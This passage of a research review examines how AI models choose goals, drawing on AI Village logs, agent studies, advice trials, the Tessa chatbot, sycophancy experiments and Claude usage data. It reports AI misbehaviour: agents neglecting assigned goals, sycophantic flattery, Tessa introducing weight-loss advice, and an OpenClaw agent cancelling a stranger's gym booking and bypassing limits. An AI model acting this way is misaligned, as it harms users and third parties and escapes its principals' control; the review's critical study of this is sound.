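The ratings are also limited evidence of good goals. Nobody played the games, and a task can be more fun to read about than to do. The comparison was uneven, because raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first task GPT-4o wrote for each profile. People wrote an average of 3.3 tasks each when the minimum was three, so they may have added some just to finish. Even an accurate rating of fun wouldn't determine what a particular person should do, since someone who is exhausted may be right to take a nap.

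Lu and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, which is also an old model. They describe it as state of the art when they registered their hypotheses, but newer models have long since replaced it. Models of about the same age differed greatly in the potion game, so it is risky to assume that all models share GPT-4o's preference for music and writing.

### Free weeks in the AI Village

Unlike GPT-4o, which only had to describe its tasks, agents in the AI Village have to carry out the goals they choose. The research initiative AI Digest has run this public project since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, an email account, and access to the internet and a group chat. The staff usually set a new goal every Monday, but according to the AI Village FAQ, they also regularly let the agents pick their own for a week. The staff try not to intervene after that, and typically send one to four steering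 messages a week.

AI Digest publishes the staff's opening messages word for word but relies on summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5 for what happened next. The summaries carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies. The warning is justified, because two summaries of the same free week in February 2026, AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) and *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* (2026), disagree about the length of the agents' log of village history. One puts it at 413 entries at the end of Day 324 of the project, and the other puts it at 93.

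The summaries also attribute the same network diagram to different agents. They are probably more reliable about the kind of project an agent took up than about how much of it the agent finished.

In the week of 6 October 2025, the staff told the agents to choose any goal except making documents or spreadsheets or tracking supposed bugs, because those activities had taken up a lot of their recent time. In the week of 8 December, the staff asked only that the agents drop their previous goal, and suggested clearing their email inboxes as a "side-quest". The table draws on the summaries in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) and *Each agent* (2025).

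| Week | Agent | Goal it chose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Art generated by code | Six pieces |
| October | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Data visualisation | An interactive graph of AI research papers |
| October | Claude Opus 4.1 | A survey of online learning platforms | The survey, then an AI ethics framework, a history of the village and a timeline of AI |
| October | GPT-5 | An archive of AI research papers | Still in progress on the last day |
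| October | o3 | A bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day | Still failing on the last day |
| October | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An automated news digest | A manual digest, with help from staff |
| December | Claude Opus 4.5 | Philosophical correspondence with people | Exchanges with several people and a published essay |
| December | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Philosophical correspondence with people | Published analyses |
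| December | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Clearing their inboxes | Apparently achieved |
| December | DeepSeek-V3.2 | A dashboard of village activity | Built |
| December | Gemini 3 Pro | A catalogue of supposed computer faults | Dropped, and replaced by a guide to avoiding its own mistakes |
| December | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A catalogue of supposed computer faults | Dropped; it then took two and a half days to receive one file |

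The staff influenced these choices more than the phrase "choose your own goal" suggests. In December, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 made the one concrete suggestion in the opening message their main project, although the staff had said they hoped the agents would focus on something of their own. In October, Claude Opus 4.1 started with something that met the conditions but was writing documents again by the third day.

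For the free week that began on 16 February 2026, the staff asked for something "new and different" and urged the agents not to sleep, wait or monitor. This ruled out rest, which was part of what people chose in Lu and colleagues' study. Several agents built tools for the village itself, including dashboards and a handbook. In two days, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which joined during the week, wrote 52 essays about the problems of groups of agents. The week ended with a joint effort to record the village's history in a log that reached 487 entries. Another free period ended on 2 April (AI Digest, 2026).

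In January 2026, the staff instead had the agents elect a leader to choose the goal for everyone. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, DeepSeek-V3.2 won after a three-way tie and a runoff. The group then spent three days debugging an interactive story before starting on a knowledge base.

### What the agents kept returning to

The agents often chose goals based on a false belief about their computers. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* describes a week in August 2025 when the agents had no assigned goal and Gemini 2.5 Pro set out to document the platform's "instabilities". The staff barred such projects in October, but when they left out that condition in December, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both took them up again. On the second day, a staff member explained that most of these faults were the agents' own errors, such as typing or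 clicking in the wrong place, and both agents changed course. Their goal would have been reasonable if the computers had been broken. A user who doubts a model's proposed goal might therefore start by checking what the model believes about the situation.

Agents also tended to continue what they were already doing. In the week before the August free week, the staff had asked them to complete as many games as they could. Once the agents could do anything, Claude Opus 4 played the number puzzle 2048, Claude Opus 4.1 worked on Sudoku, and o3 continued the previous week's search for a spreadsheet that the staff said had never existed. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that when the staff reran the games week without letting agents share information, each agent stuck with the first game it landed on. Most of the models in the potion game behaved similarly.

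Some invented goals grew too large for anyone to finish. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes agents discussing what they might do with a tool for asking humans to perform physical tasks. Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors and events across 24 time zones, praising one another's ideas as they went. Each addition made some sense given the one before. AI Digest's timeline shows that the agents worked on the project during a free period in August 2025 and lost two days because most of them couldn't open their own form.

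Kozobarich also observes that the agents seldom consult the histories and guides they write, so February's log may have been of little use, however accurate its dates were. A record of the village is an easy goal for an agent to choose because the material is readily available and every new entry looks like progress.

Tekofsky stresses that none of this was a controlled experiment. The village runs one copy of each model, which accumulates memories and reads the other agents' messages, so its choices may come from the model or from its experiences in the village. The agents could act only through a computer, so the lack of household tasks isn't evidence about whether they share GPT-4o's preferences. Tekofsky does find habits that differ by developer and override instructions. GPT-5 and o3 neglected assigned goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, though the later GPT-5.2 had not shown this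 problem.

### Fresh starts without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) removed two of these complications by giving each agent an empty memory and no other agents to talk to. He ran six models three times each. He told each agent in the prompt that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. Each agent could store notes and message a human operator, who answered only when the agent wrote first. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's closing note from one cycle became its starting point for the next.

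Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns.

| What the agent did | Runs |
|---|---|
| Set itself a project and worked through it | All three of GPT-5, all three of o3, one of Grok 4 |
| Ran experiments on its own behaviour | Two of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Grok 4 |
| Developed philosophical ideas about its own nature | All three of Claude Opus 4.1, two of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of Claude Sonnet 4, one of Grok 4 |

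One o3 run began with ant colonies and moved on to a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. The agent wrote a program to test the idea but had no way to run code, so it looked for mistakes by working through the steps in text. In one Gemini run, the agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, and then revised the experiment to predict a broader category of action.

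The results suggest that some differences in chosen goals come from the models themselves, since GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time and had no shared history to explain it. GPT-5 also favoured orderly projects in the village. Claude Opus 4.1 was less consistent across the two settings. It turned to philosophy in all three of Szeider's runs, but in the village's October week it surveyed course providers and built timelines. Internet access, colleagues and a different opening message evidently affected its choice.

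Szeider's prompt may have encouraged introspection. He told the model that it was an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" and that it existed in cycles, but he gave it no internet access. The agent's own situation was one of the few subjects available, so it isn't very surprising that 11 of the 18 runs were about that. Szeider didn't compare different wordings or sets of tools. He also set the randomness low for most of the models, which makes similar runs more likely, although Grok 4 showed all three patterns with its randomness set to zero.

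The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether people in a similar position would choose differently. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human text and does not claim that the models are self-aware. He also notes that no agent asked for greater capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended, though they had little opportunity to do so in ten cycles with so few tools.

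He suggests that such tendencies could matter when a deployed agent is idle, has an ambiguous task or is recovering from an error. An agent that finishes a user's request early might start building a filing system the user never wanted. Telling the agent to stop when it has finished would be a simple precaution, but the village's experience with spreadsheets suggests also checking that it has stopped.

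## Chatbot advice on health, work and relationships

People who ask a chatbot about their lives often bring a problem rather than a goal, such as bad sleep, a job they dislike or a quarrel with a sister, and leave the model to decide what would count as solving it. According to *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), surveys and usage data suggest that up to 20% of people who use language models regularly ask them for personal advice. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a randomised trial to test whether people act on such advice and feel better for it.

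### A 20-minute talk with GPT-4o

In July 2025, the researchers recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or thought they had chosen the wrong career. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing one of these issues with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned these participants to eight groups, one for each combination of three changes to the model's instructions.

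| What varied | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | A short instruction to keep the user safe | Detailed rules, such as giving only evidence-based advice, referring the user to experts and making decisions together |
| Type of advice | Any advice, in the manner of a good friend | Specific steps, in the manner of a skilled counsellor, therapist or physician |
| Personal information | The user's answer to one question | The same answer, plus demographic details and other questionnaire responses |

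The control group talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants reported whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had, compared with 59.5% in the control group.

Across the eight groups, only personal information reliably changed how often people followed the advice. It raised the share who did from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 8 percentage points. The researchers suspect the effect could be larger in everyday use, because commercial chatbots may remember dozens or hundreds of earlier conversations. The detailed safety rules didn't reliably change how often people followed the advice, even though they included an instruction to make decisions together, which might seem to stop a model from choosing goals by itself.

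The trial didn't separate advice about goals from advice about means. Participants chose a topic from the researchers' list, and some of the questions already contained a goal ("Would you like to lose weight?"). The model then supplied whatever goal or means was missing. In half of the advice groups, its instructions also steered it towards means. They gave avoiding coffee before bed as an example of good advice and "try to work less", which is a goal, as an example of bad advice because it showed no clear path. The 75.6% figure is therefore stronger evidence that people act on a chatbot's suggestions than that they take up goals it has chosen.

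### What the comparison can show

People in the hobby group also got advice from GPT-4o, in about four of every ten replies, and most said they had followed it. The main result of 75.6% may therefore partly reflect how willing people are to try any friendly suggestion, or to tell a researcher that they did.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the 16-point gap arose because one group contained more obliging people. But the advice groups also received more advice, and the researchers analysed only yes-or-no answers. A person who tried only one of ten suggestions could truthfully say yes, and ten suggestions offer more chances to do that than four.

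The trial didn't include a group that talked to a human adviser or a group that talked to no one, so it can't show whether people follow GPT-4o's advice more readily than a friend's, or whether their problems would have eased without any conversation.

Nobody checked what participants had actually done, and they may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Even an accurate report doesn't show who set the goal. Someone who already meant to see a doctor about their back before GPT-4o suggested it would count as having followed its advice. Participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests that existing plans aren't the whole explanation, since surprising advice is less likely to repeat one. But the researchers didn't control how surprising the advice was, so they can't tell whether surprise itself made the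 difference.

People followed advice most often when their problem was of intermediate severity. They followed it least often when severity was "very high", though 62% still said they had. The researchers also had a model grade the most important piece of advice in each chat by how consequential it was, how hard to undo and how long it would take. These ratings had no clear relationship with how often people followed the advice.

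Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because it suggests that people don't rely on a model any less when a mistake would do more harm. The concern is fair, but a high rate of following advice isn't necessarily an error. A serious problem often calls for a consequential step, such as seeing a doctor or leaving a job with a bullying manager. To know whether people relied on the model too much, one would have to know how often the serious advice was wrong for the person who received it.

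### No lasting gain in well-being

The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, work and social life into a single well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem were doing slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby, relative to where they started. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Personal information again helped a little. People whose chatbot had it were doing better at follow-up than people whose chatbot didn't, but no better than the hobby group.

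Averages can hide harm to a few people, so the team also looked at short screening tests for depression and anxiety. In each group, roughly 6–8% of participants got noticeably worse or rose above the clinical threshold, with similar rates whether they had talked about their problems or their hobbies.

Participants who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about a hobby. Following any advice may be good for people. It may also be that people who are ready to change are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better, or that people who like to please researchers are more likely to say they followed the advice and feel better.

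The absence of a benefit is limited evidence against chatbot advice. A score that averages answers to 90 questions will barely change if someone sleeps better but is otherwise the same, even if sleep was all they wanted to change. Some good goals, such as giving up smoking, can also make people less happy for a few weeks. The trial tested one short conversation with a model that OpenAI released in May 2024, so it provides little evidence about daily chatbot use or newer models.

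The study also tested a safer version of GPT-4o than the public had. A second model screened each message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any that looked harmful. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful, and that without the filter 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one.

To train the filter, the team asked doctors, therapists and careers advisers to rate examples of advice by how far they departed from best practice and how much harm they could do. In some areas the experts agreed with one another only slightly better than chance, and the team had to discard many of the inconsistent ratings. A filter like this can probably catch dangerous advice, but it is less suited to catching generally sound advice that aims at the wrong goal for a particular person.

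### How Tessa came to recommend weight loss

In 2023, the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) suspended the chatbot Tessa for giving harmful advice. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist, had helped lead the team that built Tessa with NEDA funding. The chatbot delivered a programme called Body Positive, which Wired's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) describes as a tool for preventing eating disorders, not treating them. The team wrote all of Tessa's replies in advance because they thought AI wasn't ready for these users.

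The company Cass operated Tessa for NEDA. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass upgraded its system in 2022, adding a question-and-answer feature that could generate new replies. In spring 2023, NEDA decided to close its telephone helpline after more than 20 years, and its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told the volunteers that it would begin to pivot to Tessa. She later said that the two decisions were separate and that NEDA had never meant to suggest that Tessa could replace human contact.

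Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. When she asked how it supported people with eating disorders, its suggestions included resources on healthy eating habits. When she asked for more detail, it told her she could lose one to two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and aim for a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. NEDA took Tessa down less than a day after receiving her screenshots. NEDA said in a statement, quoted in Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong* (2023), that Tessa might have given information that was "harmful and unrelated to the program".

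NEDA and Cass disagree about how this happened. Thompson said Cass had never told NEDA about the generative feature and that NEDA wouldn't have approved it. Michiel Rauws, Cass's founder, said NEDA's contract covered the change. In a news report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he added that the chatbot had performed well in most cases and drew only on authoritative sources, and that its reply had recommended consulting a healthcare provider.

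They also disagree about an earlier complaint. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders charity sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa urged her to replace crisps with "healthy" snacks such as fruit. Rauws said this text came from the prewritten script, not from generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. If Rauws is right, some of Tessa's advice already leaned towards dieting before the chatbot generated any text of its own.

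The original programme was meant to prevent eating disorders, but Tessa's reply was aimed at weight loss. These goals conflict for someone with Maxwell's history, because focusing on losing weight makes the illness worse. Maxwell hadn't asked to lose weight, and neither side described anyone deciding that Tessa should recommend it. The generated text seems to have introduced the new goal.

Rauws defends the quality of the chatbot's advice on how to lose weight. Authoritative sources may well say that one to two pounds a week is a safe rate, and it is sensible to see a doctor before starting a diet. But neither precaution would lead a chatbot to ask whether the user should be trying to lose weight at all. The public evidence comes from a few people who tested Tessa and saved the results, so it can't show how often the chatbot made this mistake. But it is enough to show that an organisation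 can lose control of the goal when a supplier changes how its software produces answers.

### Taking the user's side

Tessa introduced a goal that its user didn't have. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by treating whatever the user wants to hear as the goal. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may want to keep the friendship, but while typing they mostly want to hear that they were right. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. A sycophantic model would tell this person they were right, even if that made the friendship harder to keep.

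*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared the replies of 11 models with those of people. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving someone or breaking the law. Earlier work had dealt with people already prone to delusion or manipulation. Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to learn how sycophancy affects everyone else.

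A preprint under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), describes two experiments with 1,604 participants. It also reports a test on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of them.

In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified for roughly half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the rest. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change something about themselves.

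| Outcome in the live conversations | Sycophantic model compared with the critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher |

The effects on people's judgement of themselves were larger in the other experiment, in which participants imagined being one of the people from the Reddit posts and read a single reply. Their belief that they were in the right rose by 62% and their willingness to make amends fell by 28%. The effects may have been larger because it is easier to change someone's mind about a stranger's quarrel than about their own.

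The live experiment had no neutral condition. The critical model's instructions were as one-sided as the sycophantic model's, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from people who became *more* willing to apologise because a chatbot kept telling them they were wrong. The experiment shows that a model's stance can affect people's willingness to apologise, but not how much a flattering model changes it compared with no chatbot. No one judged who had been at fault in these real conflicts, and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

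In the transcripts, the sycophantic model mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, which may explain the effect. Participants didn't seem to notice any bias, since they called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the critical one. People who want an outside opinion may therefore not realize that the model is only repeating their own.

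Sycophancy complicates the idea that a model should choose as its user would. A sycophantic model closely matches what its user wants at the moment, but the user might reject that wish the next day. Similarity to the individual user is a good standard only once someone has specified which of the user's wishes the model should match. Counting only calm and well-informed desires would exclude most of what people want in the middle of an argument.

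The UK trial offers only mixed support for the idea that flattery makes advice more persuasive. An overall sycophancy score didn't predict whether people followed GPT-4o's advice. When the researchers later split the score into parts, they found that people followed the advice more often if the model had flattered them or seemed to seek their approval. That result needs another test because they looked at several parts after the fact.

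### Handing over many decisions at once

Experiments can show how a model's behaviour affects people, but not how often that behaviour occurs outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for worrying patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their co-authors worked at the University of Toronto and ACS, a research group.

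In one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are deeper principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. Suppose a town plans to clear a forest and a resident who cares about it asks a chatbot for help. The chatbot could disempower her in any of these three ways, by misleading her about which species live there, pressuring her into putting jobs first, or drafting a public comment that doesn't express her view.

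Deferring to someone else doesn't count as disempowerment by itself. Neither does losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, if the person can still act on their values without it. This standard is more permissive than one that requires people to make their own choices. Under it, a person could let a model choose all their goals and not count as disempowered, if the goals suited them.

The researchers could rarely tell a user's values from a transcript, so they measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They looked separately for signs that it had occurred, such as a user returning to say that they regretted sending a message. Claude models sorted and graded the conversations.

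| Kind of potential | What happens at the severe level | Severe cases, as a share of all chats | Chats with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The model confirms a delusion or invents information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the model | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

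At a rate of 0.076%, 100 million chatbot conversations a day would include about 76,000 with a severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software development, the most common use.

In one group of conversations, users came close to delegating their whole lives to Claude. Over 15 to more than 200 exchanges, they asked it what to do about medical treatment, money, parenting, business, legal matters and relationships. Claude replied with detailed plans, scripts and predictions, some of which it presented as tarot or astrology readings. The users accepted these and often reported back for further instructions. In a separate group, people were extremely dependent on the chatbot, asking it, for example, "should I shower or eat first".

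In the first group, the model chose goals as well as means, though users had often asked it to. Sharma and colleagues found that people actively sought direction in most conversations of this type and seldom pushed back. Some later regretted it. Around 50 people in one group sent partners, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or helped to write, and many then told Claude things like "it wasn't me". They had wanted something from the other person, but didn't recognise the approach taken in the message as their own.

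Users tended to like these conversations at the time. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated chats, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values, often because they had already expressed regret. It was above average when users had come to believe something false, which suggests they hadn't noticed.

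This fits the sycophancy experiments, where people also preferred the model that agreed with them. Companies use human ratings to train their models, so both teams worry that training could reward the behaviour. Sharma and colleagues tested this with one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. When they picked whichever of Claude's replies the program scored highest, the share of disempowering replies changed little.

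The sample of rated chats also showed more potential for disempowerment over time, with a sharp rise around June 2025, about when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The researchers don't attribute the rise to the new models, because the kind of user who leaves ratings may have changed, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

### How far to trust the classifier

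All of these rates depend on a model's judgement of long and ambiguous conversations. When the researchers compared Claude's grades with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of the human grade. But the scale has only four levels, from none to severe, so the grades would still count as close if Claude chose "severe" and a person chose "moderate". The boundary between these two levels matters most for the headline figures.

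Small grading errors matter more when the events being counted are rare. If Claude wrongly graded just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.076%. But the first stage of sorting missed roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would lower the measured rate. The researchers regard their counts of actual distortion as lower bounds because users who regret following the model's advice may never return to say so.

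The results contain some mistakes. When the researchers asked Claude to find people who treated it as their master, it also flagged people who made it call *them* master. They also noticed that its summaries of groups of conversations didn't always match the underlying chats. They describe the study as a broad picture rather than a precise measurement, which seems right. The large difference between relationships and software is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

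The study also covers only one company's product. It analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't distinguish someone who hands over every decision during one terrible week from someone who has done so for a year. The first person may only need support, while the second is closer to having given up choosing goals. Only research that follows the same people over time could show how many people are in the second group.

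### When a conversation helps

The first argument for AI advice is that most of it is ordinary. Well over 90% of the Claude conversations on health, and a large majority of those on relationships, showed no moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Nobody has shown harm from advice at the lowest level of the researchers' scale, where the model helps users work out their own goals and they stay in charge.

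There is also some experimental evidence of benefit. Luettgau and colleagues cite studies in which talking with an AI briefly improved people's mood, and the hobby group in their own study had a similar improvement. They also describe active research on tools built for depression and anxiety, but no consensus on whether the effects last. Unlike a general chatbot, these tools have a goal that their makers fix in advance. A person who opens an anxiety app has already decided what to work on, so the app mostly has to choose the means.

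The original Tessa was a tool of this kind, with one goal, a limited set of replies and a team that tested it with the people it was meant to help. The problems began after Cass let it answer other questions. A narrow coach is less useful to someone who doesn't know what they want, but also less likely to choose a goal for them without anyone noticing.

The best evidence that general chatbots can have a benefit that lasts beyond the conversation comes from the UK trial, which randomly assigned whether the model had personal information about the user. The benefit of this information was still present after two or three weeks, although it only brought people level with those who had talked about a hobby. This suggests that advice does less damage to people's mood, and perhaps suits them better, when the model knows more about them. But the information also made people more likely to follow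 the advice, so a model that misjudged someone's goal could lead them further towards the wrong one.

The sycophancy experiments also give some reason for hope. People who talked to the critical model were more willing to apologise than people who talked to the flattering one, so a short conversation can encourage someone to mend a friendship as well as discourage them. However, they liked the critical model less and were less inclined to use it again. A company offering this kind of help would have to accept somewhat lower user ratings.

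Neither set of experiments is a fair test of coaching. A coach usually sees a client several times, helps them state a goal and returns to it as their circumstances change. To test AI coaching, researchers would need to record what each person wanted at the start, measure their progress, and ask months later whether they were still glad to have chosen that goal. The UK trial measured general well-being after one conversation, and the sycophancy experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards. A chatbot that helps someone with something difficult and worthwhile could score worse on both measures than one that helps them towards a goal they will later abandon.

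## Personal agents that fill in what their users left unsaid

A person can ignore a chatbot's advice, but an agent may act on its own choice before its user sees it. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC News reported that a man's AI assistant, while trying to get him a place in a gym class, had removed a stranger from the waiting list. The man had told it what he wanted, but not how much he cared about the gym's rules or the other people waiting.

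### The gym waiting list

The ABC first reported the story, and other outlets have retold it. The man, called Andrew in these accounts, works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. He was experimenting with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model carry out tasks on its own. He ran it on Anthropic's Claude.

Andrew thought booking a gym class was a chore, so he asked the agent to get him into a popular morning session. Within minutes, it reported that it could book him into classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. He was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. According to The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system*, the agent replied that it had removed the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third. It explained that it had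 been testing whether the booking software would stop one member from cancelling another's place, and that the software had let the cancellation through.

Andrew asked the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* quotes the agent's apology, "I should have been more careful." Andrew then had the agent write an email warning the software provider about the flaw.

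The retellings disagree on some details. NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System* says the agent booked Andrew into a class months ahead, while Tom's Hardware says it offered him the option. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* says it gave him first place on the waiting list, which contradicts the agent's message. The software company neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters. The public evidence therefore consists of Andrew's word and his record of the conversation, part of which appears in Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

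A later test makes his account more plausible. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) summarises a security firm's reconstruction, in which an OpenClaw agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. If that is right, users can't assume that an agent that left other people's bookings alone once will always do so.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) calls the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. IBTimes UK notes that no Australian police force or regulator has publicly called it an attack, and that nobody has reported any charges. It adds that the relevant offences require proof that a person knew the access or change was unauthorised. Andrew learned of the removal only afterwards.

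### The priorities the agent supplied

Andrew set the goal of getting into the class. His request to move from fourth to first on the waiting list meant going ahead of three other people. But there are acceptable ways to move up, such as asking the gym or waiting for someone to drop out.

The agent supplied the other priorities. It acted as if Andrew's place mattered more than the stranger's, and as if it didn't need the gym's permission for anything the software let it do. It also treated a question about whether something was possible as a reason to try it. Andrew tried to reverse the removal, which is good evidence that he didn't share these priorities.

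The Australian Signals Directorate, or ASD (2026), a government agency that advises on cyber security, used the ABC's report to warn about specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The term fits if the agent was trying to move Andrew up the list. If it was testing the software, as it claimed, it was pursuing a goal that Andrew had never given it. It is hard to tell which it was doing, because an agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

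Andrew could have told the agent not to touch anyone else's booking, but few people would think to say so, and a friend running the same errand would know not to. Any request leaves out many such conditions, and the user often notices one only after an agent has broken it. The gym's software had also left out a condition, because the system behind its website didn't enforce the limits that the website showed members.

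### What people ask agents to do

Most errands are less dramatic, and the best evidence about them comes from *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025). It covers desktop use of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, from its launch on 9 July 2025 until 22 October. The AI company Perplexity makes Comet and employed all but one of the researchers.

A query counted as "agentic" only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as an email or calendar program. A web search didn't count, because it collects information without changing anything. By this definition, 55% of agentic queries were for personal purposes, 30% for work and 16% for education (figures are rounded).

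To see what people wanted from the agent, the researchers randomly sampled 100,000 of its users and had software sort all their agentic queries by topic.

| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Common uses |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | Editing documents, managing accounts, email |
| Learning and research | 21% | Course exercises, summarising research |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | Social media, videos, games |
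| Shopping | 10% | Finding and comparing products |
| Jobs and careers | 7% | Professional networking, applications |
| Travel | 7% | Flights, places to stay |

The most common task was help with course exercises, at 9% of all agentic queries. Among personal queries, shopping for goods was the largest category, at 16%. None of the ten most common tasks involved buying anything. People mostly used the agent to search, summarise or edit, though an agent searching for products still decides what makes a product worth showing.

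These users weren't typical of the public. People who had access from the first day were 4% of Comet's users but made 19% of its agentic queries. In a survey of some early users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older with a full-time job in technology. The study also left out business customers, so it probably understates the share of agent use that is for work.

The software also mislabeled some queries. When the researchers checked 1,000 by hand, its label for personal, professional or educational use was right 83% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that personal use was common, but the 55% figure is approximate.

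Yang and colleagues define agents as pursuing "user-defined goals", but the data can't show how much users left unsaid, which matters more for the choice of goals than the category of the request. A request for "a good laptop" and one that specifies the brand, screen size and budget would both count as product searches.

### Gaps that have no right answer

An agent can depart from what its user wants even when nothing goes wrong. Yang and colleagues describe a test in which someone asked Comet for a round trip from Boston to San Diego for NeurIPS, an AI research conference. They mentioned direct flights, late departures and a low price, but gave no dates.

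The agent looked up the conference dates and searched for flights. It found few late ones, so it widened the dates and discovered that overnight flights a day earlier were much cheaper. It then selected the cheapest outbound flight, looked for a return flight and presented its recommendations.

Each step is sensible, and the agent could check the conference dates. But whether a cheaper ticket is worth an extra day away depends on the price of a hotel, on work, and on who is at home with the children. The user hadn't said how to make that trade-off, so the agent searched with an assumption about how much the traveller's time was worth. Here the user could still turn down the recommendation, but an agent with permission to buy could have made the decision final.

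### What shopping agents choose

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) studied how models behave when a shopper says almost nothing about what they want. The researchers built a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The agent had to buy one for someone who had named no requirements, using its judgement about "what would work well for a typical person". The prompt gave it no information about the individual's preferences.

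The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and promotional badges. The randomization let them measure how much each change affected the agent's choice.

They assumed that every product *j* has a score *U*, which adds up the effects of its position, badges, price, rating, reviews and general appeal. The probability that the agent picks it is

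P(*j*) = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ)

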